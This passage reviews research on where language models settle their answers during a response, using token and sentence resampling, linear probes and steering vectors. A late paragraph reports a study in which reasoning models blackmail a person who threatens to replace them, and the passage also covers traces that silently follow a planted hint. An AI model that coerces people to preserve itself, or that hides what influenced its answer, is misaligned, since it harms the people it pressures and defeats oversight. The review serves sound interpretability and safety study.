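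Nobody has decoded the order of a response's points, or much of their detail, from a model's representations at the end of the prompt. The outline decoder performed too poorly to rule out that the model represents them there. But the model doesn't need to settle them by then, because it can attend to the request and its own earlier text whenever it starts a new part. Under ordinary sampling, any detailed outline would also have to remain usable after many random word choices before the model reached the later points.

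## Points in mid-response where the expected outcome changes

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even though its activation at the end of the prompt is identical. The difference must therefore come from the tokens it samples along the way. Researchers can find which tokens change the likely answer by stopping a response at different points, letting the model finish it many times from each point, and recording how often it reaches each answer.

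### Resampling from every token

*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) measured a model's expectation for each reading of an ambiguous sentence as the share of sampled continuations that fit that reading. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to every token of a response.

They first had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question, which they call the base path. At each position t, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They put each candidate w after the earlier tokens of the base path and sampled 30 completions from there. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. This gives

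o(t, w) = how often each answer occurs when token w is at position t
o(t) = Σ P(w | earlier tokens) · o(t, w), summed over candidate tokens w

o(t) is the outcome distribution, for example 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. Computing it along one response took about a million tokens, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

To find abrupt changes, they reduced each outcome distribution to its distance from the first one:

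y(t) = ‖o(t) − o(0)‖

A Bayesian change-point model then fits y(t) with a series of straight lines and estimates the probability that a new line starts at each token. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a response has a change point if at least one is more than nine times as probable as none. This method can miss a switch between two answers if the distributions before and after the switch are equally far from the starting one.

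| Task | Responses with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings (StoryCloze) | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up (CoinFlip) | 0% |

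Some of these changes are unsurprising. In LastLetter, the outcome often stays uncertain until the model writes the answer. In HotpotQA, GSM8K and AQuA, most change points come in the middle of the response. The stories more often shift gradually from one ending towards the other.

In one HotpotQA example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Other changes came at less obvious tokens. In one GSM8K response, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption", and $504 if it wrote a word there instead. The correct answer was 21. These examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often outcomes change at names, numbers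 or punctuation.

### Why a large change needs an uncertain token

The definition of o(t) limits where the outcome can change. Before the model samples a token, the outcome distribution is a weighted average over the tokens it might sample. Afterwards, only the sampled token's distribution is left. If that token had probability p, the share of any answer changes by

(1 − p) · (its share after this token − its average share after the other tokens)

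If the model gave a token probability p, writing that token can change an answer's share of the expected outcomes by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 95% can therefore change that share by at most five percentage points. In one physics question, the model gave the digit "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and these digits began different answers. If the first digit fully determined the answer, writing "9" would raise the share of the answer beginning with "9" from 54% to 100%.

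The outcome distribution can change only when a token is added, because the tokens so far already determine what the model computes before the next one. If some computation makes "Mia" more likely than "Robin", the outcome distribution before the name already reflects this. The changes after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, add up to zero, so the distribution doesn't shift in any direction on average.

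Yet Bigelow and colleagues found that the most probable change points often fall on tokens the model was very likely to write. One explanation is that the change shows up one position late. The average at the position of "Mia" still includes "Robin", so the change appears only at the next token, "Sara", which is almost certain by then. Sampling error could also produce apparent changes. According to their description, they weighted each completion by its probability, even though sampling already favours probable completions. This would give a few completions most of the weight.

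The same problems may affect their estimate of how fragile a response is. At each token, they added up the probabilities of all alternatives that would shift the outcome distribution by a distance of more than 0.6, or about 42 percentage points when there are two answers. If h(t) is this sum, the chance of completing the response without sampling any such alternative is the product of 1 − h(t) over all tokens. The paper's printed formula is instead one minus the product of h(t), which would not decline as its graphs do. The average chance ranged from 13% for MMLU to 33% for AQuA.

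These figures are hard to take literally. CoinFlip scores 20%, so most of its responses should have an alternative that substantially changes the outcome. But its outcome distributions are mostly flat, because the model nearly always reaches the same answer wherever it restarts.

The comparison of "Mia" and "Robin" is more convincing because the text before the name is the same in both cases, which means the earlier activations are too. Any difference between the two sets of outcomes must come from the name. This works like a randomised experiment in which the sampling program assigns the name.

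Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually hold an intention before they speak, while language models may decide what to say as they go. A person who accidentally says that Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel" would correct the mistake, but a model might continue with a story about a hole. The forks show that the model hadn't committed to one answer, but it could have represented both branches before the sampling program selected one. We can only check this by examining the activations.

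### Predicting and steering the outcome before a fork

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at a token from Llama 3.2 3B's activation at that token, using ten AQuA questions. They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and increases as they diverge. As a control, they gave the same text to Gemma 2 2B and tried to predict Llama's outcomes from Gemma's activations.

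At layer 8, the average KL divergence was 0.11 with Llama's own activations, 0.19 with Gemma's, and 0.85 for a baseline that always predicts the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available to another model that read the text, but Llama's activations seem to contain somewhat more.

The difference could also arise because Llama, the larger model, represents the questions better. Researchers could test this by also predicting Gemma's outcomes from both models' activations.

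The probes' task may also have been easier than it seems. Zur and colleagues tested them on tokens held out of training, but these apparently came from the same responses as the training tokens. Outcome distributions often stay constant for dozens of tokens, so a probe could succeed by identifying which part of a training response a token belongs to. Testing on new responses would rule this out.

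Zur and colleagues also steered the model towards particular answers. For each target answer, they computed a steering vector from 500 responses that reached it and 500 that reached another answer. They added this vector from token t onwards and measured how much more often the model reached the target than without steering.

One question was about the profit or loss on a book. Steering towards "3% profit", the correct answer, worked fairly well until the model wrote that it would "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", steering success dropped to nearly zero, and so did the probability that the model would reach "3% profit" without steering. Over the whole response, steering success and this probability had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation for four questions, all chosen because the model was uncertain about them, was 0.64.

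Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer, but that commitment may be in the visible text. Once the model has written "loss", every later token can attend to that word, and the steering has to counteract it. So the result doesn't show that the model had committed internally before it wrote the word. They also steered at every later token, so the experiment can't show which activation the answer depends on.

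### When the final answer becomes readable

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, applied probes along such traces in 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B they had trained on the tasks to reason more briefly and consistently. Each probe is a small network that transforms an activation, which the model's own last step then converts into token scores.

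In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counts through the sequence in its trace. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, about chance. Right after the last digit, that probability rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In Cycle, where the model must say whether a set of arrows connects two points, the probe could predict the answer only once the trace had completed a path or a loop.

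In the Parity task, the probe couldn't find the answer even though very little work was left. The trace already contained the running count and the prompt contained the last digit, so a model that looked just one step ahead could have had the answer. The probe succeeded one step later, which shows that it can read the answer when it is there, though reading it is easier once the trace contains the full count.

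This result also shows why an outcome distribution is a poor guide to what a model represents. If a model counts reliably, resampling from any point in the trace will give the same final answer, so the outcome distribution will put nearly all its probability on that answer from the start. This certainty comes from the reliability of the procedure the model will follow, and the activations may not represent the answer until the count is complete.

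Bigelow and colleagues say that in CoinFlip the model "decides" its final response at the beginning, because its outcomes hardly vary. CoinFlip is a small parity problem that GPT-3.5 might be able to solve in one step. But the outcomes would vary just as little if the model worked out the answer only at the end.

Probes could partly predict the answer much earlier in tasks that mostly require knowledge. In MMLU and the common-sense question set CSQA, probe accuracy rose well above chance within the first few tokens of the trace. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough gist, because in nearly all tasks the probe's early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it was asked to respond without reasoning. This comparison may understate what the activations contain, since a probe can miss information that the model could use.

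The early signal was still useful. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped 16% of the traces for CSQA, 12% for MMLU and none for Parity. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The probes also predicted each of the next eight tokens. In the trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. It declined later in Parity and Cycle, where the traces repeat the same phrasing at every step, so a reader could predict much of the next step from the first few. The longer horizon may therefore reflect how regular the text is. Accuracy on these tasks was much lower for Qwen3-32B, whose traces are about ten times as long.

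Similarly, probes at the first few tokens predicted trace length well for Parity, where it depends on the length of the input, but not for Cycle, where it depends on a path the model has not yet found.

### Numbers predicted at the commas between them

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, by Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, proposes that a model's expectations shift because its own text gradually replaces the prompt as the main part of the context. In their first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random adults. The researchers started 69 lists with different heights and always selected the most probable token. They then used linear regression to predict later numbers from earlier activations.

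The activation at each comma explained more of the variance in the number that came eight tokens later as the list went on, reaching nearly 0.8 in Llama and almost 1.0 in Qwen. Each guess takes up three tokens, including the comma and the space, so that number is the third one ahead.

Repetition could explain much of this rise. Models that always choose the most probable token often fall into loops, and the third number ahead is then easy to predict from the numbers already listed. The prompt asked for independent guesses, so a score near 1.0 means the model was not producing them. The regressions also had thousands of inputs and only 69 lists to fit, and the researchers describe no separate lists for testing. Comparing these results with predictions from the previous numbers alone would show whether the activations add any information.

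Yan, Zhu and Sanborn explain the rise with a Bayesian model. Write s for a possible continuation and I for the context so far:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

P(s) is the prior, which favours continuations typical of this kind of task. P(I | s) measures how well the context fits a particular continuation. They argue that human-written prompts differ from the text models produce, so at first many continuations fit the context about equally well and the prior has a large influence. As the model's own text accumulates, fewer continuations fit and the prior matters less. The model's plan should therefore shift early in the response and then stabilise.

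This account predicts that a response may start with a bias towards the prior and later correct it. To test this, the researchers showed the models 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked for 64 more. They then gave the models only their own 64 numbers and asked for another 64. The table shows the average first number that Llama produced in each round.

| True mean | After numbers from the distribution | After the model's own numbers |
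|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

The first number tended to be too low, and later numbers moved towards the true mean. But the evidence that the model's own text reduces the bias is mixed. The two rounds differ significantly for five of the seven means. The model's own numbers brought the first number closer to the true mean for three of these five, and moved it further away for the other two, 30 and −30. Qwen showed no significant difference for any mean.

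A bias can also fade without the plan changing. The researchers averaged the numbers at each position over 100 runs. If the average tenth number is about right, the expected tenth number was already about right before the model wrote the first. The plan could have included a low first number and more accurate later ones from the start. An early activation might still misrepresent the later numbers, but the researchers examined only the output.

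### Sentences that redirect a reasoning trace

Resampling from every token is too expensive for traces with thousands of tokens, so researchers have resampled from each sentence instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the two groups' final answers:

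importance = D_KL[answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence]

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, had the highest importance. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the trace and demanded an immediate answer, calculations seemed to matter most. The two methods give different results because a calculation can supply the answer even when an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable.

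In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal. The model did not calculate the correct answer, 19, until about 25 sentences later. An immediate answer after sentence 13 would still have been wrong, so the sentence changed the expected outcome by starting a procedure that would lead to the right answer.

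High counterfactual importance doesn't always mean that a trace changed course. Suppose a model writes a certain planning sentence 95% of the time. By the limit given earlier, writing it can barely change the outcome distribution, but its importance will still be high if the answers would be very different without it. Sentence 13 is clearer evidence of a change in course because the share of right answers changed when the model wrote it.

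Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Attention to a sentence correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences, and the researchers note that a sentence's position in the trace may distort these scores. In another test, they blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the token probabilities in later sentences changed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that this doesn't measure the effect on the particular sentence the model wrote, and proposes a causal model of the links between sentences.

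Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model expresses the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

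They also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or suggested alternatives. The model changed its plan after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of those sampled from the model at that point. Some kinds of sampled sentence eliminated blackmail, but the handwritten ones had little effect on the final decision, so a visible change of plan can be temporary.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for traces in which a model alternates between refusing and complying with a request. Between 71% and 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Many could still have had a moderate effect, because a difference of less than about 14 percentage points may not be significant with 100 samples on each side. The researchers also cut the trace off and generated the response immediately, so they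 would miss swings that affected the response only through later reasoning.

Some influences on a model's answer build up over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first i sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually with i, with no single sentence responsible for most of the effect, so looking for one turning point in these traces would be misleading.

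A reasoning trace may continue after the final answer appears. *APR* (2026) marks the end of the sentence where that answer first appears and treats the repetition after it as redundant.

### Boundaries, content words and sampled tokens

Bigelow and colleagues resampled individual tokens and found that outcomes changed at names, numbers and an opening parenthesis. Bogdan and colleagues resampled whole sentences and found changes at those that plan or backtrack, but any word in such a sentence could be responsible. This difference in units may explain why their results seem to disagree. Resampling every token of sentence 13 would show whether the outcome changed at its first word or only at the mention of the decimal conversion.

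A full stop or newline can substantially change the expected outcome only if the model might well have continued the sentence or paragraph instead. The expected outcome is more likely to change at the first word of the next sentence, because the model can usually start a sentence in many ways. For example, a model that writes "Wait" has probably begun to backtrack. None of these studies measured how often the expected outcome changes at the start of a sentence compared with the middle.

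The activation at a boundary can contain new information about upcoming text even when the outcome distribution doesn't change. This could explain why later numbers in a list of heights can be predicted from the activation at a comma, and why the topic of the next paragraph becomes readable at the paragraph break. In both cases the model may be retrieving or computing something that its earlier text had already made likely. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the positions where their probe was most confident of the final answer were mostly near the end of the trace, while the positions where the next token was most uncertain were spread throughout it.

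Tracking the outcome distribution and a probe's predictions through the same response would help separate the effect of sampling a token from the effect of internal computation. If the probe's predictions change while the outcome distribution stays the same, the model has probably just computed or retrieved an outcome that was already likely. If both change right after an uncertain token, the token caused the change. Before that token is sampled, a probe can at best predict the probability of each outcome.

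An internal representation could still influence the outcome beyond its effect on which token is sampled. To test this, researchers could patch the activations before "Mia" with ones from a run that favours Robin Tunney, force the model to write "Mia Sara" anyway, and sample the rest. If the final answers shifted towards Robin Tunney, the later text would depend on the earlier representation as well as on the name. If they didn't, the representation would affect the outcome only by changing which name the model was likely to write.
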